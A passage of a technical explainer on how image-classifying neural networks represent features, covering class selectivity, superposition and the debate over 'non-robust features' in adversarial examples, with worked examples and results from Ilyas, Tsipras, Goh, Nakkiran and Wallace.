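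where $\bar a_{\text{class}}$ is the unit's average response to images of one class and $\bar a_{\text{others}}$ its average over all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that responds only to cats has a selectivity of 1.

Leavitt and Morcos added an adjustable term to the training objective that could encourage or discourage selectivity. According to Meta AI's own summary of the work (2020), reducing selectivity had little effect on accuracy and sometimes improved it, while increasing selectivity reduced accuracy significantly. The less selective networks were also more robust to blur and noise, but were easier to fool with deliberately altered images. The company concludes that if a network can recognise cats well without cat neurons, researchers should not try to understand networks by studying cat neurons.

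That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. A network trained to avoid cat units shows that a network can classify images without them, but an ordinary network may still rely on the ones it has, and the removal experiments suggest that it does. A good whisker unit would also respond to cats, tigers, otters and seals, so its selectivity for any one class would be low. Training that discourages class selectivity might not suppress such a unit, and could even favour it. Consistent with this, Zhou and colleagues found that units that matched a concept well tended to spread their contribution over many classes. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence against units for whole classes, such as cats, than against units for parts, such as whiskers.

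### Units or directions

The unit that responds to both cats and cars is evidence against the claim that each part has its own unit, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that networks use parts. A layer with 500 units has at most 500 directions that are exactly at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly so, and their number grows exponentially with the number of units. A network that still works with slight interference between features can therefore store many more features than it has units, and a researcher who inspects single units will see several features mixed together.

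Gorton (2024) applied a sparse autoencoder to the early layers of InceptionV1. This method expresses a layer's response as a combination of a few directions from a long list. None of the network's individual units detected curves well at certain orientations. The autoencoder found additional curve detectors that filled some of these gaps, and it split some mixed units into simpler components. Looking only at units had therefore made the network appear less orderly than it was. However, curves are much simpler than whiskers, and success in the early layers does not guarantee that the method will separate features as well in later ones.

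Many researchers have since stopped treating the single unit as the natural thing to study. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that the variables in a network's computation are generally not its neurons. They compare these variables to subatomic particles, which scientists have to postulate and then discover. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, is more sceptical. He argues that the available evidence does not justify a general belief that units, or even whole layers, stand for individual aspects of the things a network is trained on. These positions are closer than they sound, because Duede objects to a general belief, which a handful of well-studied units that detect curves and dog heads cannot establish.

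On present evidence, the claim that every part has its own unit is false, at least for the networks that people have examined most closely. The claim that networks detect some of the parts that people name has much better support. The evidence is strong for curves, if those count as parts, and reasonable for beds, wheels and dogs' heads. It is weak for whiskers, where it rests mostly on what people have seen in computed images of one mixed unit.

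The removal experiments cannot settle what the label depends on. Setting a "snow" unit to zero removes its response to snow and also its response to anything else in the pixels that drives it, so either could be responsible if the class score falls. The curve detectors show how sensitive a well-behaved unit can be to changes that people barely see, and Bau and colleagues describe adversarial attacks on a classifier as attacks on the units that matter most to a class. A unit may fit the name "snow" on every ordinary photograph and still pass on a signal that nobody would recognise as snow.

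## What is a non-robust feature?

If networks use signals that nobody would recognise as snow or whiskers, researchers need a definition of those signals that does not depend on what people can see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed a definition that compares how well a feature predicts the label on ordinary images with how well it does so after an attacker has changed every image by up to a fixed amount.

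### The definitions

In a task with two classes, the label $y$ might be +1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. A feature $f$ turns an image $x$ into a number. Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale every feature so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. Without this scaling, multiplying a feature by ten would make it look ten times as useful.

A feature is **ρ-useful**, for some number $\rho$ above zero, if

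$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big]\;\ge\;\rho$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of labelled images, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The product $y\cdot f(x)$ is positive when $f(x)$ and $y$ have the same sign, so the average is positive if $f$ tends to be high for cats and low for dogs. When the two classes are equally common, this average is the ordinary correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. If $f$ tends to be high for dogs instead, we can flip its sign, and $-f$ is a useful feature.

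A useful feature is **γ-robustly useful**, for some $\gamma$ above zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\;\ge\;\gamma$$

The set $\Delta(x)$ contains every change $\delta$ that the budget allows for image $x$, and "inf" is the lowest value that any of them can produce. The attacker knows the label and the feature, and picks a new $\delta$ for each image.

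A **useful, non-robust feature** has a usefulness clearly above zero but fails the robustness condition for every $\gamma\ge 0$. Its average under attack is therefore negative, so the attack must make the feature point to the wrong class on average, not just weaken it.

The definition of a non-robust feature doesn't refer to human perception, so it doesn't imply that such features are incomprehensible to humans, although Ilyas and colleagues describe them as brittle and therefore incomprehensible. In a small photograph, for example, a cat's whiskers may be only slightly lighter than the fur behind them, and an attacker might erase them, or draw new ones on a dog, within a modest budget. A function that measured whiskers would then be non-robust, even though people understand what whiskers are. Conversely, a large watermark that happened to appear on every cat photograph in a collection would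 give a robust feature that has nothing to do with cats. Experiments are needed to determine whether the non-robust features that networks actually use are meaningless to people.

### Why standard training does not favour ears

Ilyas and colleagues model a classifier as a weighted sum of features, like the last step of a real network. It answers "cat" if $b+\sum_f w_f f(x)$ is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The simplest loss that rewards agreement with the label is minus the average of $y$ times this sum. Multiplied out, it is

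$$-\,b\,\mathbb{E}[y]\;-\;\sum_f w_f\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big]$$

Each feature affects the loss only through its weight and its usefulness. If a measure of ears and a measure of faint speckle both have a usefulness of 0.8, swapping their weights doesn't change the loss. Adversarial training treats the two differently because it computes the loss after the attack, which may make the speckle measure indicate the wrong class without doing the same to the ear measure.

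This argument considers only the training objective. For a network to learn the speckle feature, it must also be able to compute it, and the training procedure must find it. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept in *Discussion and Author Responses* that a dataset may contain useful non-robust features that only certain network designs can learn.

### An example with 101 inputs

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) introduced a simple type of artificial dataset that shows the difference between the two kinds of feature. Suppose that each "image" consists of 101 numbers and that the two labels, +1 and −1, are equally common. Feature A is the first number, which is always +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Each of the other 100 numbers is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.3 times the label and variance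 1, so any one of them has the right sign only 62% of the time. Feature B is the average of these 100 numbers.

Averaging keeps the mean at 0.3 times the label but cuts the standard deviation from 1 to 0.1. B therefore has the wrong sign only when it is more than three standard deviations from its mean in the direction of zero, so it is right 99.87% of the time. If only accuracy matters, B is the better feature.

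An attacker who can change every number by up to 0.6 can shift all 100 weak inputs against the label. Their means then go from 0.3 to −0.3 times the label, and B is right only 0.13% of the time. A keeps its sign because the attacker can only lower +1 to 0.4.

Applying the definitions requires scaling both features to unit variance. A already has unit variance, and its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. B's variance over both classes together is 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.10, so its standard deviation is about 0.316. After scaling, its usefulness is 0.3 / 0.316, or about 0.95. The attack reduces A's usefulness by 0.6 and B's by 0.6 / 0.316, or about 1.90.

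| | A (one strong input) | B (average of 100 weak inputs) |
|---|---|---|
| Right without an attack | 95% | 99.87% |
| Right under attack | 95% | 0.13% |
| Usefulness without an attack | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Usefulness under attack | 0.30 | −0.95 |

B is a real regularity in the data, and more data would confirm it. The attack moves each weak input by less than its standard deviation, so none of them looks unusual afterwards. The small shifts matter because they all push the average the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues explained the panda in the same way.

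A feature is robust or non-robust only with respect to a particular norm and budget. B's usefulness under attack reaches zero at a budget of 0.3 and A's at 0.9, so both features would be robust at a budget of 0.2 and neither would be at 0.95.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in this dataset, even a cleverer classifier that combined A and B could not be both accurate and hard to fool. A classifier that is wrong on a fraction $e$ of ordinary inputs is right on at most a fraction $19e$ of attacked ones. A classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs therefore has at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% has at most 76%.

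The number 19 comes from cases in which A and the weak inputs indicate different classes. In ordinary data this happens mostly because A is wrong, which is 5% of the time, so a very accurate classifier has to follow the weak inputs. The attack makes the weak inputs look exactly like those of the opposite class, while A is still right 95% of the time. These conflicts look the same as the ordinary ones, so the classifier follows the weak inputs again and gets the label wrong. They are 95 / 5 = 19 times as common as the ordinary conflicts.

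The proof assumes complete knowledge of the data, so its result doesn't depend on overfitting. It therefore supports Ilyas's explanation of why adversarial training lowers accuracy. In this example, the most robust choice is to use A alone, which reduces accuracy from 99.87% to 95%.

Tsipras and colleagues also proved how training affects a simple linear classifier when the weak inputs are slightly stronger, with a mean of 0.4 times the label. Standard training gives more than 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs but less than 1% under an attack large enough to reverse the weak inputs. Adversarial training gives 95% accuracy in both cases.

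They built this dataset so that accuracy and robustness would conflict, which need not happen in other datasets. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar task in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but standard training still finds a fragile one. Some evidence suggests that real data resembles the example, at least for handwritten digits. When Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers on MNIST, the standard classifier gave weight even to inputs that were only weakly correlated with the label, while the robust one ignored the inputs with the weakest correlations. Standard training on only the better-correlated inputs also produced a robust classifier.

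### Two measures of distance

A budget of 0.6 is large compared with the gap between the classes on a weak input but small compared with the gap on A. Ilyas and colleagues generalised this comparison using a task in which each class is a cloud of points drawn from a normal distribution. The clouds are centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and share a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how widely they spread in each direction.

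Suppose there are just two inputs. The first has mean ±1 and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean ±0.1 and standard deviation 0.1. Either input alone gives the right answer 84% of the time. The best classifier weights each input by its mean divided by its variance, so the first gets a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.1 / 0.01 = 10. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.2 can shift the second input by the whole distance between the average cat and the average dog. The same shift in the first input covers only a tenth of the distance between the two averages for that input.

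A measure of distance that suits this data would count standard deviations. The Mahalanobis distance does so:

$$d(x,x')=\sqrt{(x-x')^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-x')}$$

By the data's measure, a step of 0.2 has length 0.2 along the first input and length 2 along the second, while the attacker's norm gives it the same length in both directions. The main result of the two-cloud model is that this mismatch makes a classifier vulnerable. A non-robust feature is a direction in which a step is short by the attacker's norm but long by the data's measure.

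The precise theorem concerns an attacker who pays a penalty for the size of each change instead of facing a fixed limit. If $C$ sets the size of the penalty, the attack adds the following amount to the loss of a model with standard training:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(1+\frac{1}{C\sigma_i-1}\right)^{2}-d$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\sigma_i$ is the variance of the cloud along its $i$-th axis. For a given total variance, the sum is smallest when all the $\sigma_i$ are equal. The cloud is then round, and the two measures of distance agree up to scale. With $C=4$ and a total variance of 2 in two dimensions, a round cloud gives 1.56, while a cloud with variances of 1.5 and 0.5 gives 3.44.

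The theorem is narrower than its summary in words. Even a round cloud has some vulnerability, so the mismatch accounts for only part of the damage. The formula also leaves out $\mu$, the position of the classes. It measures how improbable an attacker can make a point look under the fitted model, not how often the label changes. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020), which studies classification directly, shows that the best robust classifiers for two such clouds are linear under a condition on $\mu$. Its proof also rewrites the attacker's budget in terms of the Mahalanobis distance.

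A second theorem describes adversarial training. The model still learns the correct $\mu$, but in place of $\Sigma$ it learns

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2}$$

where $I$ is the covariance of a round cloud and $1/\lambda$ is zero without an attack and grows with the budget, at least while the budget is small. At $1/\lambda=0$ the formula gives back $\Sigma$. At $1/\lambda=0.1$, the variances in the two-input example change from 1 and 0.01 to about 1.19 and 0.137, and the weights change from 1 and 10 to about 0.84 and 0.73. Adversarial training has made the classifier far less sensitive to the second input, although that input is as good a guide to the label as the first. (The proof covers a slightly simplified version of the problem, which becomes exact as the number of inputs grows.)

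The third theorem is about gradients, the directions in which a classifier's score rises fastest. In the same example, the standard classifier's gradient is 79 degrees from the line joining the centres of the two classes, and the robust classifier's gradient is 35 degrees from it. Ilyas and colleagues proved that adversarial training improves this alignment for the least favourable position of the centres. They conclude more broadly that adversarial training imposes a preference on the classifier, since people choose the norm and the classifier learns to rely less on whatever conflicts with it.

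### A robust feature mixed with static

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, went looking for non-robust features in weighted sums of pixels, where their robustness is easy to calculate. Let $a$ be the list of weights, and assume that the pixels have an average of zero. The usefulness of the feature under attack is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big]\;-\;\varepsilon\,\frac{\lVert a\rVert_{*}}{\lVert a\rVert_{\Sigma}}\qquad\text{where}\qquad f(x)=\frac{a^{\top}x}{\lVert a\rVert_{\Sigma}}$$

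The first term is the ordinary usefulness. In the second, $\varepsilon$ is the budget and $\lVert a\rVert_{*}$ is the most that an attacker with a budget of 1 could change the weighted sum. When the budget limits the change to each pixel, $\lVert a\rVert_{*}$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The denominator $\lVert a\rVert_{\Sigma}$ is the standard deviation of the weighted sum over the data. For feature B, the 100 weights of 1/100 add up to 1 and the standard deviation is 0.316, so the formula gives 0.95 − 0.6 / 0.316 = −0.95, as before.

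Goh applied this to the truck and frog images in CIFAR-10, using the singular vectors of the data, a standard set of patterns that can be combined to form any image in the dataset. The patterns with finer detail were less robust and less useful. None of the patterns was clearly both useful and non-robust, so Goh used two methods to build features that were.

One construction, which follows Tsipras and colleagues, takes every pattern below a certain level of robustness, gives each the sign of its correlation with the label, and adds them up. Each pattern is nearly useless on its own, but the sum is useful and still fragile. The sum is a version of feature B made from real photographs.

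The other construction mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. It starts with feature A and adds 100 new inputs that are pure noise, each with variance 1. Their average, scaled up to unit variance, is uncorrelated with the label, but an attacker who moves each input by 0.6 can shift it by 6. Adding this noise feature to A and dividing by √2 gives a mixture that also has unit variance. Its usefulness is 0.90 / √2, or about 0.64. Under attack that falls by (0.6 + 6) / √2, to about −4.0. The mixture therefore meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although all its usefulness comes from A.

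This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the definition to pick out hidden patterns. A perfect measure of whiskers with static added would also be a useful, non-robust feature. A network full of such mixtures would be easy to fool, but it would still recognise cats by their whiskers, much as people commonly think.

Ilyas and colleagues concede in their paper that the definition allows such mixtures, and Engstrom and colleagues reply that the experiments rule them out as an explanation of the results. In those experiments, the group altered images so that a network assigned them to a wrong class, relabelled them with that class, and trained new networks on them. If the attack had reversed only static, A would still have indicated the original class, so the new networks would have learned to connect A with the wrong label and failed on real photographs. They actually did much better.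 Goh agrees that the experiments distinguish the two constructions, and considers finding a definition that also does so an open problem.

### Does every dataset have non-robust features?

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) rejects the definition as "vacuous" because it implies that every dataset has non-robust features. For every robust feature, there is a non-robust feature that takes the same values on all the data.

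Such a twin is easy to construct. Colour values in an ordinary image file are whole numbers. Let $f$ be a robust feature, and let $f'$ equal $f$ on images whose values are all whole numbers and $-f$ on all other images. The two agree on every photograph, so they are equally useful, but an attacker who adds 0.001 to a single value reverses $f'$. No one expects a network to learn such an absurd function, but under the definition, every function from images to numbers is a feature. We therefore learn nothing about cats or photographs merely from the fact that a collection of cat photographs has non-robust features.

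The published reply to Nakkiran focuses on a separate demonstration that some attacks exploit no useful feature, and does not answer this point. But the reply to Goh also works here. Adding 0.001 to a pixel gives another network nothing from which to learn what a cat looks like, so $f'$ cannot explain why networks trained on the relabelled images recognise real ones. This is a good defence of the experiments, but the definition plays little part in it. The evidence that non-robust features matter has to come from what networks learn, and it covers only the networks and attacks that someone has tested.

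Another way to avoid the problem is to count fewer functions as features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) counts only the units in a network's last hidden layer. This excludes $f'$ unless some network has learned it, but it makes a feature a property of the classifier instead of the data. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) instead defines features as patterns in the data. Each class has one strong, robust pattern and one weak, non-robust pattern that appears in many more parts of the image. This makes proofs possible, but it assumes the structure that Nakkiran wanted a definition to detect. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) generates similar artificial data and acknowledges that the result is an approximation.

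Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, keep the original formulas but apply them only to "data features", which must be statistically correlated with the data. They want to separate these features from the blind spots of a single network. The restriction does not answer Nakkiran's objection, because $f'$ is correlated with the label exactly as strongly as $f$. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) uses a stricter criterion that considers whether a feature is also useful in other kinds of training, such as learning without labels.

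Researchers also disagree about what it means for a feature to survive an attack. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the idea to many classes by calling a feature non-robust if a tiny change makes it indicate some other class. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) discusses a definition under which a feature is non-robust only if an attacker can make its values for the two classes nearly coincide. Suppose a feature is 0 for all dogs, −3 for half the cats and 3.2 for the other half. The average for cats is only 0.1 higher than for dogs, so an attacker who can move each value by 0.2 can reverse the correlation. But the values for cats and dogs would remain far apart, and a classifier that used the distance from zero could still separate them.

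Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, measure accuracy instead of correlation, and call a useful feature non-robust only if an attacker can make it wrong nearly every time. Against an attacker with a budget of 0.35, feature B has a usefulness of −0.16 but is still right 31% of the time. It is therefore non-robust by Ilyas and colleagues' definition but robust by Tsilivis and Kempe's.

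Tsilivis and Kempe also come closest to answering the objection that the definition is vacuous. In the limit of infinite width and very small training steps, a network behaves like a kernel machine, a simpler model whose predictions depend on a fixed measure of similarity between images. The output of a kernel machine is a sum of separate functions, one for each eigenvector of the table of similarities between training images. Tsilivis and Kempe treat these functions as the features. The network design and the training data determine the whole list, so nobody can add an $f'$ to it.

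They then tested each function on new images, with and without an attack. When the task was to tell cars from aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, many of the first 100 functions were useful but non-robust, and these looked random to people. The functions with the largest eigenvalues, which such a network learns first, tended to be robust. The distinction between robust and non-robust features is therefore real, at least for these models. But the networks are idealised, and the tasks were small, using only two classes of CIFAR-10 images and the handwritten digits of MNIST.

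## Can a network learn to classify real images from non-robust features alone?

Ilyas and colleagues made four new training sets from existing images to find out whether ordinary networks also learn non-robust features, and how useful those features are on real photographs. They trained new networks on each set by the standard method and tested them on unaltered photographs. In all four sets, a photograph of a dog can be labelled "cat", but the sets differ in what the researchers did to the photograph first.

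The experiments used two image collections, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which merges 203 of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones such as dog, cat, bird and insect. The main networks were ResNet-50s, which are convolutional networks with 50 layers.

### Copying the last hidden layer

The robust dataset starts from an adversarially trained network. For every photograph in the original training set, say one of a cat, the procedure makes a substitute:

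1. Run the network on the cat photograph $x$ and record $g(x)$, the outputs of its last hidden layer.
2. Pick another training photograph at random, say one of a dog.
3. Change the dog photograph's pixels in small steps, looking for the image $x_r$ that minimises $\lVert g(x_r)-g(x)\rVert_2$, the distance between its last hidden layer and the cat's.
4. After 1,000 steps (on CIFAR-10), store the result with the label "cat".

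The network computes its scores from the last hidden layer, so it gives the substitute nearly the same scores as the cat photograph. Every feature it uses therefore predicts the label about as well as before. The rest of the picture comes from the dog. The substitute for the next cat may start from a lorry or a frog, so these other features don't correlate with the label across the whole set. This argument assumes that matching the last hidden layer doesn't change any other features, which the researchers couldn't guarantee.

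Adversarial training discourages a network from using non-robust features, so the substitutes should contain mainly robust ones. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with a standard network and called the result the non-robust dataset. In the robust dataset, the substitutes resemble the photographs they replace, so the substitute for our cat photograph looks like a cat. In the non-robust dataset, they mostly resemble the photographs they started from, so the picture labelled "cat" still shows a dog.

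The table gives the accuracy of the resulting networks on CIFAR-10's real test images, with and without an attack. The attack budgets use the $\ell_2$ norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Training method and training set | No attack | Attack, ε = 0.25 | Attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original photographs | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original photographs | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
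| Standard, robust dataset | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, non-robust dataset | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

A network trained in the standard way on the robust dataset withstood nearly half of the smaller attacks, while one trained the same way on the original photographs withstood almost none. The difference must therefore come from the images. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that no single ingredient of standard training, such as the ResNet design, makes networks fragile on every dataset. The network trained on the robust dataset also remained robust when the researchers attacked it with up to 2,500 steps of PGD, so it is unlikely that it seemed robust only because the attack was weak.

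Still, 48% is far below the 82% that adversarial training achieves. In a version of the robust dataset that started from random noise, accuracy under the smaller attack was 77% on the altered training images, 62% on new images altered in the same way, and 48% on ordinary test images. Part of the shortfall is therefore overfitting, and part is distribution shift, since the network was trained on synthetic images and tested on real ones.

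The 87.7% in the last row does not prove that non-robust features are enough on their own. A standard network's last hidden layer contains all the features the network uses, including robust ones, so if the network measures whiskers, the procedure copies that measurement too. The procedure also sets no limit on how much the dog photograph can change, so it can copy features that a small change could not reverse.

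### Changing the dog within a budget

The other two datasets impose such a limit. Ilyas and colleagues trained a standard network, took each training photograph $x$, chose a target class $t$, and used PGD to find

$$x_{\text{adv}}=\underset{\lVert x'-x\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\;L(\theta,x',t)$$

This attack lowers the error for the class the attacker wants, whereas the attack on the panda raised the error for the correct class. The researchers then stored $x_{\text{adv}}$ with the label $t$ in place of its original label. For CIFAR-10 the budget was 0.5, which, if spread evenly, changes each of the 3,072 numbers in an image by about 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. A person still sees the same dog, even though the image is now labelled "cat".

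In the random-target dataset, each photograph gets a random target class, so one dog is labelled "cat", another "ship" and another "truck". In the fixed-target dataset, the target is always the next class on the list, and the last class's target is the first. Restricted ImageNet's list begins with "dog" and "cat" and ends with "insect", so all the dogs are labelled "cat" and all the insects "dog". In CIFAR-10, the dogs are labelled "frog" and the birds "cat".

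Anyone who learned the classes by looking at the fixed-target images would give the wrong answer for every real photograph. The networks did much better:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-target dataset | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed-target dataset | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 gives the clearer result because its classes are equal in size, so guessing would score 10%. In Restricted ImageNet, 118 of the 203 original classes are dog breeds, and always answering "dog" would score about 58% if the test images are spread evenly over those classes. But training on the fixed-target dataset gives a network no reason to favour "dog". The most common label in that dataset is "cat", which is correct for only about 2% of the real test images. The 64.4% is therefore stronger evidence than a comparison with 58% suggests.

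The networks also generalized to CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers collected to check whether people had tuned their methods to the old one. Accuracy was 55% after training on the random-target dataset and 44% after training on the fixed-target dataset.

Nakkiran inferred an unpleasant practical consequence. Suppose someone alters every training photograph in the same imperceptible way but keeps the correct labels. By the symmetry of the rule, a network trained on these photographs would learn to shift the classes by one, calling cats "birds" and dogs "deer". Based on Ilyas and colleagues' figures, it would do so 43.7% of the time.

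### Why the fixed-target result is stronger

Accuracy on the fixed-target dataset is lower, but harder to explain by anything other than non-robust features. Tsipras and colleagues' artificial data, with its features A (one strong input) and B (the average of 100 weak ones), shows why. Suppose an attacker moves every input by 0.6 towards the target class and then relabels the example with that class. The next table gives the average product of each feature and the new label. A network trained on the altered data would learn to use a feature correctly if this number is positive and backwards if it is negative.

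| | Random targets | Fixed targets (the classes swap) |
|---|---|---|
| A, robust | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| B, non-robust | 1.90 | 0.95 |

With random targets, A starts with no correlation to the new label, because dogs are as likely to be labelled "dog" as "cat". The attack then nudges A slightly towards the target every time, which is enough to create a correlation of the right sign. A network could therefore learn A, the robust feature, and do well on real data. With fixed targets, A starts with a correlation of −0.90, because every dog is labelled "cat" and every cat "dog". The attack adds 0.60, which is too little to reverse the sign. A network that learned from A would therefore misclassify real images, so only B can explain a network's success on them.

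Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much this matters for real photographs. Goh took ten features from a robust linear classifier, one for each CIFAR-10 class. Each is a weighted sum of pixels, so its robustness can be verified by calculation. Goh then trained a linear classifier on the altered images using only these ten features. It classified 23.5% of the real test images correctly when trained on the random-target dataset, but only 6.81% when trained on the fixed-target dataset, which is worse than the 10% expected from guessing.

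The article compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%. The total should be 63.3%, because Goh's test used CIFAR-10 and that is the accuracy the network trained on the random-target dataset reached there. Goh seems to have copied the 87.9% for Restricted ImageNet from the neighbouring column of Ilyas and colleagues' table. (The 44% that Goh compares with 6.81% is the correct CIFAR-10 figure.) With the right total, the leaked robust features could account for more than a third of the accuracy instead of about a quarter. If we count only accuracy above the 10% expected from guessing, they could account for 13.5 of 53.3 points, or about a quarter.

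Even the corrected share is a rough estimate. Goh calls 23.5% a weak lower bound, because a deep network could pick up robust features that no weighted sum of pixels can express. But Goh checked robustness only against changes of up to 0.25, half the budget used to make the dataset, so some of the ten features might not count as robust at 0.5.

Ilyas and colleagues had run a control that supports the same conclusion. They remade both datasets by attacking an adversarially trained network, which has few non-robust features to exploit. Networks trained on the new random-target images reached 25.2% on real photographs, and those trained on the new fixed-target images reached 5.8%. Goh got similar figures with a very different method. Engstrom and colleagues accept the objection to the random-target dataset and reply that it was one of their main reasons for making the fixed-target one. This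 reply is convincing. Leakage makes the 63.3% from the original random-target dataset considerably weaker evidence, but it does not affect the 43.7% from the fixed-target one.

### Two sets of clues that disagree

The images in the fixed-target dataset contain two sets of clues to their labels. A network can learn that images that look like dogs are labeled "frog", or it can learn the faint patterns for "frog", and both rules fit the training data. To see which rule a network had learned, the researchers tested it on real photographs twice, once with the true labels and once with every label shifted to the next class. High accuracy on the shifted labels means that the network relied on the visible content.

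| Images made by attacking | True labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network, ℓ₂ (Ilyas and colleagues) | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained network, ℓ₂ (Ilyas and colleagues) | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| Standard network, ℓ₂ (Nakkiran) | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Standard network, ℓ∞ (Nakkiran) | 23.7% | 40.4% |

In the first row, the network's answers matched the non-robust clues more often than the visible ones. Engstrom and colleagues take this as a sign that networks can prefer non-robust features to robust ones. Nakkiran's repetition gives this only limited support, because the preference was slight with an $\ell_2$ attack and reversed with an $\ell_\infty$ attack. The experiments are not identical, since Nakkiran's $\ell_2$ budget was five times the original and the attack took 10 steps instead of 100. But a preference that depends on such choices can't be a general fact about networks.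 In every row made from a standard network, accuracy on the true labels was still well above 10%, even though the network was learning wrong answers from the visible content.

*Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) repeated the experiment on a larger scale with another network design, WideResNet. For $\ell_2$ attacks, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 77.1% with random targets and 42.8% with fixed targets. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, it was 77.2% and 51.5%, the latter more than double Nakkiran's result with fixed targets. The random targets also excluded each photograph's true class. In the 2019 version, about one image in ten kept its correct label by chance, and the new result shows that the method works without those images.

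Results were weaker on other collections. On MNIST's handwritten digits, accuracy with $\ell_\infty$ attacks fell from 89.1% with random targets to 10.3% with fixed ones, which is no better than guessing. On Fashion-MNIST, small greyscale pictures of clothing, it fell from 61.4% to 22.9%. Kumano and colleagues also tried attacks that change only a few pixels, but by any amount. With fixed targets, these gave accuracies of 16.8% on CIFAR-10 and about 1% on the other two collections. Perhaps digits and clothes have such strong and simple shapes that a network learns little else, but the experiments don't test that. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that networks can also learn from non-robust features alone in biomedical images, while *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* reports that these features are of little use in other kinds of training.

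### Features that transfer

Useful non-robust features would also explain why an image altered to fool one network often fools another. If two networks trained on similar photographs learn similar non-robust features, a change that reverses the features in one will reverse them in the other.

Some network designs should be better than others at learning the non-robust features that a ResNet-50 uses. Ilyas and colleagues predicted that these designs would do well after training on the fixed-target dataset, which was made by attacking a ResNet-50, and that normally trained networks of the same designs would be easy to fool with images altered to fool a ResNet-50. They tested five designs, and those that learned more from the dataset were also fooled more often by transferred attacks when trained normally. The same held when they counted an attack as successful only if the second network gave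 the exact class the attacker wanted.

The correlation could have another source, since it rests on only five designs. A design that resembles ResNet-50 might share many quirks with it, useful or not. Nakkiran addressed this by keeping the design fixed and varying the attack. He attacked one ResNet-18 while also lowering the error of ten other ResNet-18s on the correct class. The resulting images fooled the first network but not the others. With an $\ell_2$ budget, ordinary PGD images made a newly trained ResNet-18 give the attacker's class 82.5% of the time, compared with 1.7% for the new images. A network trained on fixed-target images made with the new attack predicted the true label 2.8% of the time and the shifted label 70.8% of the time.

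So when the attack stopped transferring, another network could learn almost nothing about real photographs from the new dataset. Engstrom and colleagues added this dataset to their plot of the five designs, and it fell on the same line. This is better evidence for the link than the original five points, because similarity of design can't explain the new point.

### Is the second network just copying the first?

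A standard network determined the changes to every image in the random-target and fixed-target datasets. The datasets may work because they transfer what that network learned, and small perturbations may play no special role. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) argues that the 2019 experiments are a disguised case of distillation, which trains one network to imitate another.

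Wallace's main experiment uses unaltered photographs. A ResNet-18 went through the CIFAR-10 training photographs only twice, so it still made many mistakes, and its accuracy on the test set was 63.1%. Wallace ran it on all 50,000 training photographs, discarded those it classified correctly, and kept the other 18,768 with its wrong predictions as their labels. If it classified our dog as a "cat", the dog photograph went into the new set labeled "cat". A new ResNet-18 trained only on this set classified 49.7% of the real test images correctly, which is more than Ilyas and colleagues got from the fixed-target dataset.

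Wallace tried a stranger version with two unrelated collections of images. He trained a network to read MNIST's handwritten digits with 99.1% accuracy, then had it label the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST. The network could only answer with a digit, so it labelled a dress "8", for example. A new network trained on these labelled clothes read handwritten digits with 91.04% accuracy, though it had never been trained on a picture of one. Adjusting the brightness and contrast of the clothing pictures to match MNIST raised the accuracy to 94.5%.

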